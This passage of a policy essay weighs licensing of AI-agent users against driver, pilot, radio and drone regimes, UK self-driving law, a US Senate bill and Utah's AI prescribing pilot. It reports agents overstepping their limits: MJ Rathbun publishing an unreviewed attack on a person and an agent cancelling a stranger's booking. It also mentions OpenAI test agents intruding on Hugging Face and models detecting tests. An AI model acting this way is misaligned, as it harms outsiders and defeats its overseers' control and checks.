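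Limited privileges, like those of a student pilot, might have done more. If a beginner's agent could propose code changes on its own but needed approval for each public post, the attack would not have been published until the user approved it. The user might still have approved it without reading it. Willison points out that people who have to click "OK" every few steps stop paying attention, and Anthropic warns against laws that would require approval of every action. Anthropic has an interest in saying this because it sells the agent, but the concern about tired users seems sound. An approval step would work better if it covered only a few kinds of action, such as publishing or cancelling someone else's booking.

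The skills that matter are also changing quickly. Since Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual users in August 2026, software has taken over much of the checking that users used to do. Willison thinks this is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it would not have prevented the action in 11 percent of cases. He worries most about prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read. Users can reduce that danger by carefully choosing which accounts an agent may use, and that skill may well be worth teaching. But an exam written in early 2026 would have tested people on approving commands that many of them no longer see.

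The need for competence doesn't yet justify a license. LaFollette's conditions require a test that picks out competent people at least moderately reliably, and nobody has shown that such a test exists for agent users. The Australian driving trial is a further reason for caution, because better knowledge didn't mean fewer crashes in it.

### Bad intent

An agent can research a person, write an attack and publish it for very little money, and Shambaugh's experience suggests that the person behind it can stay hidden. He argues that it hardly matters whether the user ordered the attack on him, because the case shows how easily somebody else could order one. This is a persuasive description of the danger, but it doesn't show that officials could identify dangerous users in advance.

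A character check, like the one for a handgun in Connecticut, would have searched the user's record. The user's identity isn't public, so we can't say what the check would have found. If the user simply neglected the agent, which is the more likely account, there may have been nothing to find. The grounds for refusing a gun permit are fairly directly connected to shooting someone, but no similar evidence links a person's record to misuse of an AI agent. The most plausible ground for refusal would be a court order for stalking or harassment, since the person could use an agent to continue the same behavior, but this would cover only a small group of people.

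The number of malicious users is also unclear. The riskiest group of actions in Anthropic's study involved planting hidden code to steal access keys, disguised as ordinary programming. These actions averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy on the study's ten-point scales. Anthropic believes many of them were security tests, but it couldn't tell the tests from real thefts.

People who plan to harass someone, like the truckers who planned to break the CB rules, also have little reason to apply for a license. They could run a downloaded model on a home computer, where no provider would ask for a license. This reason applies in part, because some people will use agents to hurt others. Courts can punish those who are caught, but there is no evidence yet that screening every user would stop many of them.

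### Answerability

The need for someone to answer for an agent applies more clearly than any other reason except harm to strangers. After the attack, Shambaugh had no one to complain to, so he asked everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. The agent's comments didn't help, because it said both that a person had deployed it and that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh learned the account of the agent's user only because the user chose to give it.

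The law is unsettled as well. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, found no clear answer, even for agents belonging to large AI companies. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, argues that corporate liability can work but doesn't cover agents that have no owner. MJ Rathbun had an owner, but that made little practical difference to Shambaugh while the owner stayed silent.

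Amateur radio rules have long made a licensed person responsible for a station, even when it runs under automatic control. Under a similar rule for AI agents, MJ Rathbun's user could not have used "I did not review the blog post" as an excuse, because failing to review it would have been the violation.

A call sign probably would not have prevented the attack directly, since the agent published it while the user wasn't watching. But with one, Shambaugh or the website hosting the agent's account could have contacted the user within hours and demanded that they take the post down and stop the agent. If the user had refused, Shambaugh would have known whom to sue. A user who knows that complaints will reach them also has a reason to reply with more than ten words when an agent reports trouble. This last effect might be the most valuable, but it is a guess about human behavior that nobody has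 tested with agents.

The call sign need not make the user's name public. Shambaugh found clues to the user's location and background but kept them to himself because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. A license plate avoids this problem fairly well, because anyone can read the number but usually only the authorities can look up the owner.

Shambaugh has called for rules that would make AI agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, hold those owners liable, and require online platforms to enforce this. The platforms' role is essential because an agent's user could copy someone else's identifier, or leave it out as easily as CB users left out their call signs, unless the sites where the agent posts refuse accounts without a valid one.

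Requiring people to register their agents under a real name would be enough to give Shambaugh someone to contact, without an exam or a character check. A license would also make it possible to ban people from running agents after they had misused one. That would be useful against a user who ignores complaints, but a court could also ban one offender without making everyone else apply for permission.

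## Where the comparison with drivers, pilots and radio amateurs fails

Strangers need protection from some agents, and someone should have to answer for what those agents do. A license could still be a poor way to achieve either, because driver and pilot licensing depends on testing the person at the controls, and an autonomous agent chooses its own actions.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "goal autonomy", which stays with the user, from "solution autonomy", which the agent has. In the phone bill example, the user decides that the dispute should end and how much the agent may spend. The agent decides what to write, what to concede and when to pay. Testing how well the user negotiates with phone companies would achieve little, because the agent does the negotiating.

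### Testing the car instead of the driver

Self-driving cars raised the same problem earlier. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* responds by testing the vehicle. To pass, a car must be able to drive itself safely and legally on at least some roads, without anyone watching it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately.

The Act requires the car to drive to an "acceptably safe" standard, with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offense. The transport secretary must draw up safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The result depends on place and conditions, so a car could pass for motorway driving and fail for city driving. Reed and colleagues describe this as effectively a driving test for vehicles.

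Learner drivers take the test one by one because their skills differ. Self-driving cars of the same type should all drive much the same way, so a single authorization can cover every car of that type. The government can suspend an authorization if a vehicle commits a traffic offense or no longer passes the test, or on suspicion of either while it investigates. A fault in one car could therefore stop automated driving in thousands of others.

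Every authorized vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" responsible for making sure the vehicle continues to pass the test. The entity may be the manufacturer, as Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains. It must be reputable, financially sound and competent, and its name must appear in a public register.

### The person in the driver's seat

Some cars can drive themselves for only part of a journey, so a person has to be ready to take over. Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls this person the "user-in-charge". The user-in-charge sits in the car and could control it, but isn't doing so. If the car goes through a red light while an authorized feature is driving, the user-in-charge commits no offense.

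This protection has limits. The car may issue a "transition demand", which tells the user-in-charge to take control within a certain time. The demand must be noticeable and give the user enough time to prepare, and the car must keep driving safely in the meantime. A user who hasn't taken over when the time runs out becomes answerable for what happens next, unless the car fails to deal safely with the missed handover. The protection also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, leaving the car illegally parked, or tampering with the equipment to use it where it isn't authorized.

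The user-in-charge's immunity also does not cover their own "condition or qualifications". The law otherwise treats them as the driver, so they would still have to be sober and hold a driver's license. The licensing requirement may change, because the government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* includes plans to develop or adapt the rules on driver licensing.

A similar rule might suit agents that stop to ask their users for help. MJ Rathbun's user, who dismissed the agent's questions, behaved much like someone who ignores a car's demand to take the wheel. But the rule would work only if the agent reliably asks when it should, and MJ Rathbun apparently published its attack without asking.

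### Journeys with nobody in charge

The Act also lets the government license operators for cars that drive with nobody able to take over, and perhaps nobody inside. A licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems during a journey, and must meet the same conditions of reputation, finance and competence as the authorised self-driving entity. It would be a crime to use such a car on a public road unless it had both an authorised feature and a licensed operator. The maximum sentence would be two years in prison, or life if the car killed someone.

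The Act still requires a license for these journeys, but the operator who oversees the car holds it. That operator is in a similar position to an amateur radio control operator whose repeater runs overnight. The financial condition makes the model harder to apply to individuals, because few people who run an agent at home could show they can pay for serious damage. Compulsory insurance might solve that, if insurers could price the risk.

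### How much of the Act is in force

Most of this is still a plan, and the provisions on authorization, the user-in-charge and licensed operators had not come into force as of June 2026. The government can't authorize any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve the safety principles. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a consultation on ten draft principles closed on September 9, 2026. CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

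A few parts of the UK's self-driving regime have started. Since January 2026, the offenses of tampering with a vehicle and fitting unsuitable parts have covered software. A permit scheme for automated passenger services began on May 15, 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). From January 7, 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving" or "driverless" to market a vehicle to UK users unless the government has listed or authorized it as able to drive itself.

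Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on September 3, 2026, but a licensed driver sat in every car and remained legally responsible for it. Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) reported that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026) said that several US and Chinese cities had fully driverless passenger services but nobody had launched one in Europe. The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would apply in London.

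The Act therefore shows how Parliament chose to divide responsibility, but there is no accident record yet to show whether the division works.

The committee's doubt applies even more to agents. Reed and colleagues point out that testing and certification of self-driving vehicles are specific to one activity, while agents are a general-purpose technology. An examiner can list the roads and weather a car must cope with, but not everything that people will ask an agent to do. An agent that writes good code may handle a quarrel with a stranger badly.

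The user's judgement would still matter even if the machine were tested. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know their models' limitations but not how people will use them, while users know their own plans but may not know how the model tends to fail. The user chooses the goal, the accounts the agent can use and the spending limit. These are decisions about delegating work, so a test of them would have little in common with a road test.

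### One user, many copies

A driver can drive only one car at a time, but a user can run fifty agents at once. Suppose that each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seriously harming someone in any given month. A user with one agent then has about a 1.2 percent chance of causing such harm in a year. If the risks are independent, a user with fifty has about a 45 percent chance (1 − 0.999^600). But copies of the same model with the same instructions may all make the same mistake on the same day. Harm would then occur less often but affect more people each time.

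In the break-even test, the expected harm rises with each extra agent while the cost of getting a license stays the same. This is a reason for more control over heavy users. But a license that is the same for a user with one agent and a user with fifty doesn't account for most of the difference in risk.

Drone regulation suggests a remedy, which is to require a permit for the whole operation, because that permit can limit the operation's size. Under current US rules, most commercial pilots must keep their drone in sight unless they get a waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. They also need a waiver to fly more than one drone at a time. Part 108, a proposed FAA rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, would require every operator to have an operating permit or certificate, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA rule to allow drone operations beyond visual line of sight*.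 *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the final rule was still under federal review on December 3, 2026.

A graduated license could similarly let a beginner run one agent and add more later. But agents are harder to count than drones, because an agent can recruit other AI systems as assistants. An authority could avoid arguments about counting by limiting the total messages or spending across all of a user's agents.

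### An exam that goes out of date

Someone who passed a driving test in 1990 can drive a new car today, because the pedals and the rules about giving way have hardly changed. The work of running an agent changes much faster. Auto mode has already made approving commands a much smaller part of it, and users can switch to a different model in minutes. Even if the model stays the same, an agent's behaviour may change with use, a process that researchers cited by Reed and colleagues call "runtime behavioural drift".

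A review every 24 months, as pilots have, would probably be too slow to keep up with AI agents. The FCC's tests for radio technicians fell behind radio technology in the same way.

One solution is to keep particular products out of the exam. Questions about which accounts to give an agent, how to stop it, and what to do when a stranger complains should stay relevant for years. The exam could then be short and cheap. It wouldn't test most technical skills, but MJ Rathbun's user and Andrew don't seem to have lacked those.

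The Act handles changes in the machine better. The company behind a self-driving car must ensure that the car continues to pass the test, and the government can change or suspend the authorization if it doesn't. A provider could have a similar duty whenever it releases a new version of a model, and users would not need to retake an exam.

### Foreign agents without license plates

Countries commonly let visitors drive on a foreign license, and a visitor's car still has a plate. But an agent running in one country can write to someone in a second country through a website based in a third. The message need not show where the user lives, or even that an agent wrote it. A country could therefore license all its own residents without protecting anyone from harassment by a foreign user's agent.

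Governments can help each other with enforcement. The Act would let the UK demand information from a regulated company at the request of a foreign authority that does similar work. For agents, this would help only if both countries had such an authority and the one making the request knew whose agent it was looking for.

Checks by websites could work across borders, because a site can refuse an agent no matter where the agent runs. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, S. 5051, would create part of such a system. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, companies that supply agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, before their agents could use special interfaces on the platforms the bill covers. The bill also calls for technical standards that would let platforms verify an agent's identity and registration, and it would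 allow platforms to revoke a malicious agent's access.

The bill mainly concerns shopping and similar tasks, and was still before a Senate committee when the firm described it. It registers providers, so a victim might learn which company supplied an agent without learning who ran it. It also doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and so appear to be the user. An unregistered agent could avoid the check by using an ordinary account if the site couldn't tell it from a person.

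### Models that run without a provider

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. When people run their own copy, no company handles their requests, so none can ask for a license or cut off someone who has lost one. The developer can't recall the copies either.

Cars, like open-weight models, run without checking for a license, and countries still license drivers. The largest open-weight models need more computing power than most people have at home, so many users rent it, and the rental company could check for a license. An agent also needs an email account, a bank card or an account on a website to affect most strangers. The companies that supply these could require the name of a responsible person, whichever model the agent uses.

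These checks would still miss some harassers, because even a small model on a home computer may write abusive messages well enough.

A strict license for hosted models could make things worse by encouraging people to use downloaded ones, which have no provider to watch for misuse. Some boat owners went without a radio rather than pay for a license. Users who wanted to avoid an exam would have an easier choice, because they could switch to a downloaded model and keep running agents. This is a good reason to make any license cheap and easy to get, at least for low-risk users.

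### Speech, study and ordinary work

A driver's license covers one activity, whereas an agent might help the same person look for a job, study for an exam and organize a petition in one day. Nebraska's conditions for licensing exclude work that consists mainly of things people in general do, and much of what agents do seems to fit that description. Anyone who failed the test could lose a tool that their classmates and coworkers use every day.

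In the United States, licenses that restrict constitutional rights, such as speech or gun ownership, face extra legal limits. In 2002, the Supreme Court ruled against an Ohio village that required people to get a permit before going door to door to promote a cause. The permit was free and routinely issued, but the Court still thought it burdened speech too much. A license to let an agent send political messages might fail for similar reasons. It is less clear whether a message the user has never read deserves the same protection.

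The problem shrinks if the license covers only a few actions. Anyone may listen to the amateur radio bands, and only transmitting requires a license. Similarly, people could freely use agents to read, draft, calculate, work on their own files, and take any action they approve first. They would need a license only to let an agent contact strangers or spend money without approval.

This would leave most study and a good deal of work alone. It would still restrict publishing, which has the strongest claim to protection, although an unlicensed user could publish anything after reading it. Having to read everything first is a small burden for someone who sends one letter but a large one for someone who answers hundreds of messages a day. It would also be hard on people who use agents because a disability makes it difficult to approve each step, and a fair scheme would need some exception for them.

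### Checking permission before an agent acts

A license to run AI agents would be easier to enforce than a driving license if the agent used a hosted model. A driver who has lost their license can still drive, because a car will start for anyone who has the key. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and the agent has to send a request there each time it needs the model to choose a next step. The provider can check the user's license before answering, so the agent could lose access to the model within minutes of an authority withdrawing the license.

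This could make compliance much higher among users of hosted models than among drivers, without anything like roadside stops. It might also have worked on MJ Rathbun's user, because each provider whose models they used could have checked their license against a shared register. Without a shared register, a user banned by one provider could move to another.

A provider would also have to know which requests need a license. Anthropic can tell when someone has turned on auto mode in Claude Code. Requests from independent agent software are harder to classify because they may look the same whether or not a person approves each action. The provider would then have to trust what users declare, or require a license for more activity than the law intends. Some people would also borrow or buy access to a licensed person's account.

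Fast withdrawal is also risky, because an agent might stop after paying for something but before arranging delivery, or a mistaken report could cut off somebody's work before they could object. The Act's rules for cars offer some guidance. They allow a quick suspension on suspicion, but it has to end soon after the investigation does unless the government finds proper grounds to continue it, and the company can appeal. A user-in-charge who could not reasonably have known about a suspension keeps the usual legal protection.

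Checking customers' licenses does not cover agents that a provider runs itself. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported that the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, came from OpenAI's own test agents. A license for individual users would not have applied to them.

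## Choosing whom to license: the user, the agent or its provider

Licensing companies instead of users would leave gaps too. MJ Rathbun's user combined models from several companies, so a license for any one of them would have covered only part of what the agent did. Existing proposals differ on who should hold the permission: the person who runs the agent, whoever built that particular agent, or the company that supplies it.

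### A driver's license for AI users

One proposal would require anyone who uses an advanced AI system to hold an "AI driver's licence". Applicants would prove their identity, take an online course on ethics and safety, and pass an online test. This would take about 5 to 12 hours and cost little. An international body such as ISO, which publishes industrial standards, would write the requirements, and independent organizations would issue the licenses. AI companies that served anyone without a license would face penalties.

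Making companies check the license is the best part of the idea, because a company that hosts a model can deny access to anyone without one. The training course is harder to defend, since the randomized trials of driver education found no clear reduction in crashes. Supporters also concede that training users doesn't guarantee that the model will behave safely. For example, Andrew had only asked his agent a question when it cancelled a stranger's gym booking.

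The proposal would also cover the wrong people if the aim is to control unattended agents. It would apply to systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, and the Act sorts systems mostly by purpose, such as screening job applicants or grading exams. A recruiter who reads every recommendation the system makes would need a license, but the user of MJ Rathbun, an agent that wrote code and a blog, probably would not.

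The license would require no background check, which seems right as long as nothing links a person's record to misuse of agents. It would also come in only one class, despite the difference between running one agent that sorts files and running fifty that write to strangers.

### Vetting by AI companies

AI companies already choose who may use some of their models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) says the two products use the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI has a lighter check. In 2025 it began requiring a government ID from developers who wanted some of its most advanced models, and each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days.

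Anthropic's vetting resembles the British rifle certificate, because the applicant needs an acceptable reason. OpenAI's ID check is closer to registration.

Neither arrangement is a license in the legal sense. Someone refused by one company can lawfully go to a competitor or download a model, and usually can't appeal the refusal in court. This kind of vetting also screens for misuse rather than careless supervision. A biologist with access to Mythos has given a good reason to ask about viruses, but hasn't shown that they would check on an agent left running overnight.

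### Certificates for agents

Feng and colleagues propose certifying the agent instead of the person. An "autonomy certificate" would set the highest level at which an agent may run, on a five-level scale of autonomy from operator to observer. Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts and tools, in one setting.

To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a set of evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level of autonomy. An outside body, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would run its own private tests and then either issue the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before dealing with the agent.

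In the proposed test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it succeeds often enough, it counts as fully autonomous. Otherwise, a person helps, at first only by approving or rejecting actions and later by giving advice or sharing the work, until the agent reaches the required success rate. The amount of help it needed determines its autonomy level.

A weakness of this test is that an agent may need help either because its developer built it to ask or because it is bad at the task. An incompetent agent that never asks could receive a reassuringly low level. The records of what the helper did should reveal some of these cases, but an authority would need to check them as well as the score.

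A certificate also limits how independently an agent acts, but it doesn't show that the agent acts well. An agent certified to ask for approval only when it gets stuck could still publish an insult without asking, because it can write one without getting stuck.

Changes to the agent or its setting would require renewing the certificate, although minor updates could go through a faster review. This deals with the problem of exams going out of date, but it would be hard on people who assemble their own agents. MJ Rathbun's user switched models, and the agent could edit the file that described its character. Either change could have invalidated a certificate. Certification suits a product that a company sells to thousands of people better than an agent that someone keeps adjusting at home.

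### Driving exams for machines

In *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) argue that familiar routines such as driving exams may build more trust in autonomous systems than technical checklists do. This is plausible, because most adults have taken a driving test and few could interpret a safety engineer's report. But people can trust a poor exam, and trusting an unsafe machine makes it more dangerous.

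German engineers have begun to try such exams on cars. For a 2025 trade fair, TU Munich's *The ultimate challenge for autonomous driving* invited companies to earn a symbolic "Autonomous Driver Licence" on country roads, highways and Munich city streets. All About Industries' *Autonomous driving testing methodology trialed under real traffic conditions* reports that in June 2026 TÜV, a group of German inspection bodies, tried out a new road-test method in Berlin with a research car called Edgar.

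The Munich organizers gave entrants detailed data on the whole test route to make taking part easier. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but if a real exam did the same, engineers could tune their software to the route. Learner drivers who memorize a route gain much less, because they still have to steer, brake and watch for pedestrians themselves.

An older objection applies even if the exam route is secret. *A driver test for self driving cars* (2016) points out that completing the drive without a crash can't prove software safe, although a crash can prove it unsafe. Examiners can pass a teenager after a short drive because they already know a good deal about how 16-year-olds see, learn and react. For software, the nearest substitute for that knowledge is evidence of careful engineering, so an examiner would also have to inspect how the company built the system.

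Unlike with cars, an examiner can cheaply run thousands of tests on an agent. The tests could use imitation websites and invented strangers, including a waiting list that the agent could jump by cancelling somebody's booking. If an agent completes n independent tasks without a serious failure, we can be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than about 3/n of such tasks. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 tasks without a serious failure. That is feasible for software, but the result would be weak evidence about tasks unlike those in the exam, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

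### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah widens a machine's privileges in stages, much as other authorities do with teenage drivers. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI writes first prescriptions for acne. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

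The company holds the permission under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which gives it 12 months of relief from certain rules, but only for the service described in its proposal and safety protocol. The agreement states that this relief is not a state endorsement. Patients and third parties can still sue if the AI physically harms them, except under laws the agreement waives.

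The reviews can detect frequent errors but not rare ones. If the physician finds no serious mistake in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be about 3 percent. After 500 clean cases, it could be about 0.6 percent. That may be acceptable for acne creams but far too high for a drug that can kill.

An earlier Utah pilot lets another company's AI renew existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10 percent, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting by class is sensible, because 250 correct renewals of one kind of drug are weak evidence about another. Even so, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern in April 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

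A similar scheme for home agents could require approval of the first 100 public posts, then a check of some later ones. Finding a reviewer would be difficult. Utah's reviewer is a licensed physician with a professional reputation to lose, but a home agent's reviewer would be the user, who may click "OK" without reading. A provider could check a sample instead, but it would then be reading its customers' messages.

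### Registering providers: the AI AGENT Act

S. 5051, the AI AGENT Act, would give people a right to use agents before it restricted anyone. The text released for discussion in June 2026, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would require online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers to let a user's agent shop, post and change settings on the same terms as the user. The sponsor's summary, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act*, presents the bill mainly as a way for small companies to compete with large ones.

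In return, providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to use the special interfaces. The FTC could accept a provider's own statement that it met the terms, and the FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The FTC could remove a provider that failed to meet its duties. This is stricter than ordinary registration because somebody evaluates the provider, but it isn't a license to run agents in general, since an unregistered agent could still act outside those interfaces.

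The draft also counts anyone who runs an agent only for themselves as a provider, so hobbyists would have to register if they wanted to use the interfaces. Davis Wright Tremaine, describing the bill as introduced, writes that it assumes consumers get their agents from other companies. It is therefore uncertain how the bill would treat someone like MJ Rathbun's user.

Most of the agent's duties in the draft protect its user. It must keep the user's data safe, follow the user's directions, avoid foreseeable harm to the user and keep records that the user can see. The user can't sign these protections away. Strangers get much less protection. The draft requires the care of an "ordinarily prudent person", which a court might extend to outsiders, but the complaints procedure mentions only users, platforms and agents. The bill also wouldn't have helped the person who lost a place in the gym class,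 because a gym's booking system presumably has far fewer than 50 million customers.

The bill also leaves open who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that if a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books a far more expensive one than they expected, the bill has no rule for dividing the loss among the user, the hotel, the platform and the provider.

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the bill on July 21, 2026. The Congressional Record (2026) lists no co-sponsors and shows that the bill went to the Senate's commerce committee. No further action had been reported by early December. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, after which a senator would have to introduce the bill again.

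Some senators prefer to make companies pay for harm. At a hearing on September 30, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri promoted a planned bill to make technology firms liable for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Liability works well against large companies, which are easy to find and can usually pay. It would do less about individuals who run downloaded models, who may be hard to find and unable to pay.

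### Personal use under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act doesn't license users. It puts some duties on "deployers", the people and organizations that use an AI system, but Article 2(10) exempts individuals whose use is purely personal and non-professional. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would delay many of the rules for high-risk systems but would not remove this exemption, so it appears still to apply.

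The exemption depends on why someone uses an agent, not on what the agent can do to others. It doesn't cover a freelancer whose agent drafts invoices, but it may cover a hobbyist whose agent writes to strangers all night. Providers keep their own duties in both cases, and laws on defamation and fraud still apply to the hobbyist.

| Arrangement | Who holds the permission | What somebody checks | Status in December 2026 |
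|---|---|---|---|
| AI driver's licence | User | Identity, a short course and a test | Proposal |
| Company vetting | User or organization | Identity or purpose | In use, but not required by law |
| Autonomy certificate | Developer, for one version of an agent | How much the agent does without its user | Proposal |
| Utah prescribing pilot | Company, for one service | A safety protocol, then the AI's decisions | Approved for 12 months |
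| AI AGENT Act | Provider, including some users in the June draft | Compliance with duties, mostly to the user | Bill in a Senate committee |

### The break-even test for agent users

An individual license passes the break-even test if q·r·p·L, the harm it prevents per person, is greater than q·k + d, the cost of complying plus the value people lose by giving up the activity. The following values are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for agents:

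- p = 1 in 10,000, the chance that a user's agents seriously harm an outsider in a year;
- L = $200,000, the average loss when that happens;
- r = 0.25, the share of that harm the license prevents among people who comply;
- q = 0.6, the share of people who comply;
- k = $30, the yearly cost of complying.

The cost is about right for a short online course. Seven and a half hours at $20 an hour comes to $150, or $30 a year over five years. r is probably on the high side, given the results of driver education. A compliance rate of 60 percent is between the rate for truckers with CB radios and the rate for California drivers.

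The license prevents 0.6 × 0.25 × 1/10,000 × $200,000 = $3 of harm per person, and compliance costs 0.6 × $30 = $18 per person. The license therefore costs more than the harm it prevents, even if nobody gives up using agents.

If the average loss is $20 million instead, the license prevents $300 of harm per person and passes as long as d is below $282. For example, if each person who gave up agents lost $1,000 a year in convenience or income, the license would pass if 10 percent of people gave them up (d = $100) but fail if 30 percent did (d = $300).

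### Which assumption decides the result

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Harm prevented per person | Compliance cost per person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 | $18 | Fails |
| Everyone complies | $5 | $30 | Fails |
| License prevents all harm among those who comply | $12 | $18 | Fails |
| Complying costs $10 a year | $3 | $6 | Fails |
| Serious harm is ten times as likely | $30 | $18 | Passes if d is below $12 |
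| Each user runs 50 agents, each as risky as one user above | $150 | $18 | Passes if d is below $132 |
| Average loss is $20 million | $300 | $18 | Passes if d is below $282 |

The result depends mainly on p·L, the harm that a typical user can be expected to cause in a year, which is $20 in the first set of numbers. With r and k unchanged, it must exceed $120 for the license to pass, even if d is zero. Improving the exam isn't enough, because at $20 the license fails even with a perfect exam. Cheaper rules have a better chance. If registration prevented only 10 percent of the harm, it would break even at a cost of $2 a year per person, provided it deterred nobody.

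The row for 50 agents suggests exempting people who stay below some limit on unattended messages or spending, much as the FAA exempts ultralights.

The $20 million figure is an average, and one disaster could account for most of it. For example, 999 in every 1,000 serious incidents might cost $200,000 each, and the other might be a disaster costing about $20 billion. The license then passes only if it can prevent the disaster. A course might make users more careful with their email accounts but do nothing about a deliberate attack or a hidden fault in the model. In that case, r is 0.25 for the ordinary incidents and zero for the disaster, and the benefit falls back to about $3 per person.

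If rare disasters make up most of the expected loss and come from faults in the model, testing the model would do more than testing its users. If the disasters come from a few malicious people, screening, safeguards and tracing are more relevant. A user exam is most useful against ordinary mistakes that careful people can avoid, and it is justified only if those mistakes are frequent or cause fairly large losses.

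### Data that would settle it

The most useful data would be the number of serious harms to outsiders and the number of people running agents unattended. At the assumed rate, 100,000 users would cause about ten such incidents in a year. If exactly ten occurred, the 95 percent confidence interval for p, the yearly rate per user, would run from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 10,000. With an average loss of $200,000, the license would fail at every rate in that range.

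AI companies have enough users for such a count. The study of Claude Code alone covered about 235,000 people. But a company often can't see whether anyone was harmed, and the victim often doesn't know which company's model was involved. Identifiers on agents and a place to report harm would let researchers match reports of harm to company records. Insurance claims and court awards could then show how large the losses are, though a few years of claims might include no disasters.

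Measuring how much harm a license prevents would be much harder. If researchers randomly assigned users to take the course or not, they would need about 2.2 million users in each group for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 25 percent fall in harm from a rate of 1 in 10,000 users a year. The DeKalb County driving trial had about 5,400 students in each group. A more practical trial would count less serious incidents, such as upheld complaints about unwanted messages. If 1 user in 100 had such an incident each year, about 22,000 users per group would be enough. But a course that reduces complaints may not reduce serious harm.

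Companies could estimate d fairly easily. When one introduces an identity check or a compulsory course, it can count how many people stop using its agents and ask them why. It should also find out how many switched to a competitor or a downloaded model, because those people have avoided the rule without giving up the activity.

### A checklist for any proposal

1. Take a real incident and trace how the rule would have changed it. Who would have had to do something differently, and would they have known that in time?
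2. Can people tell, before they start an agent, whether they need permission?
3. Does passing the test predict less harm to outsiders, or only better knowledge of the rules?
4. What happens to the permission when the model, the tools or the number of agents changes?
5. How would officials find someone who never applied, used a downloaded model or lived abroad?
6. Would registration, insurance or a limit set by the websites prevent most of the same harm at a lower cost?
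7. Does the proposal pass the break-even test with figures for people likely to comply, counting only harm that the license could prevent?
8. What can people still do with agents if they fail the test, and who hears their appeal?
9. When will the legislature review the rule, and what result would lead it to repeal the license?
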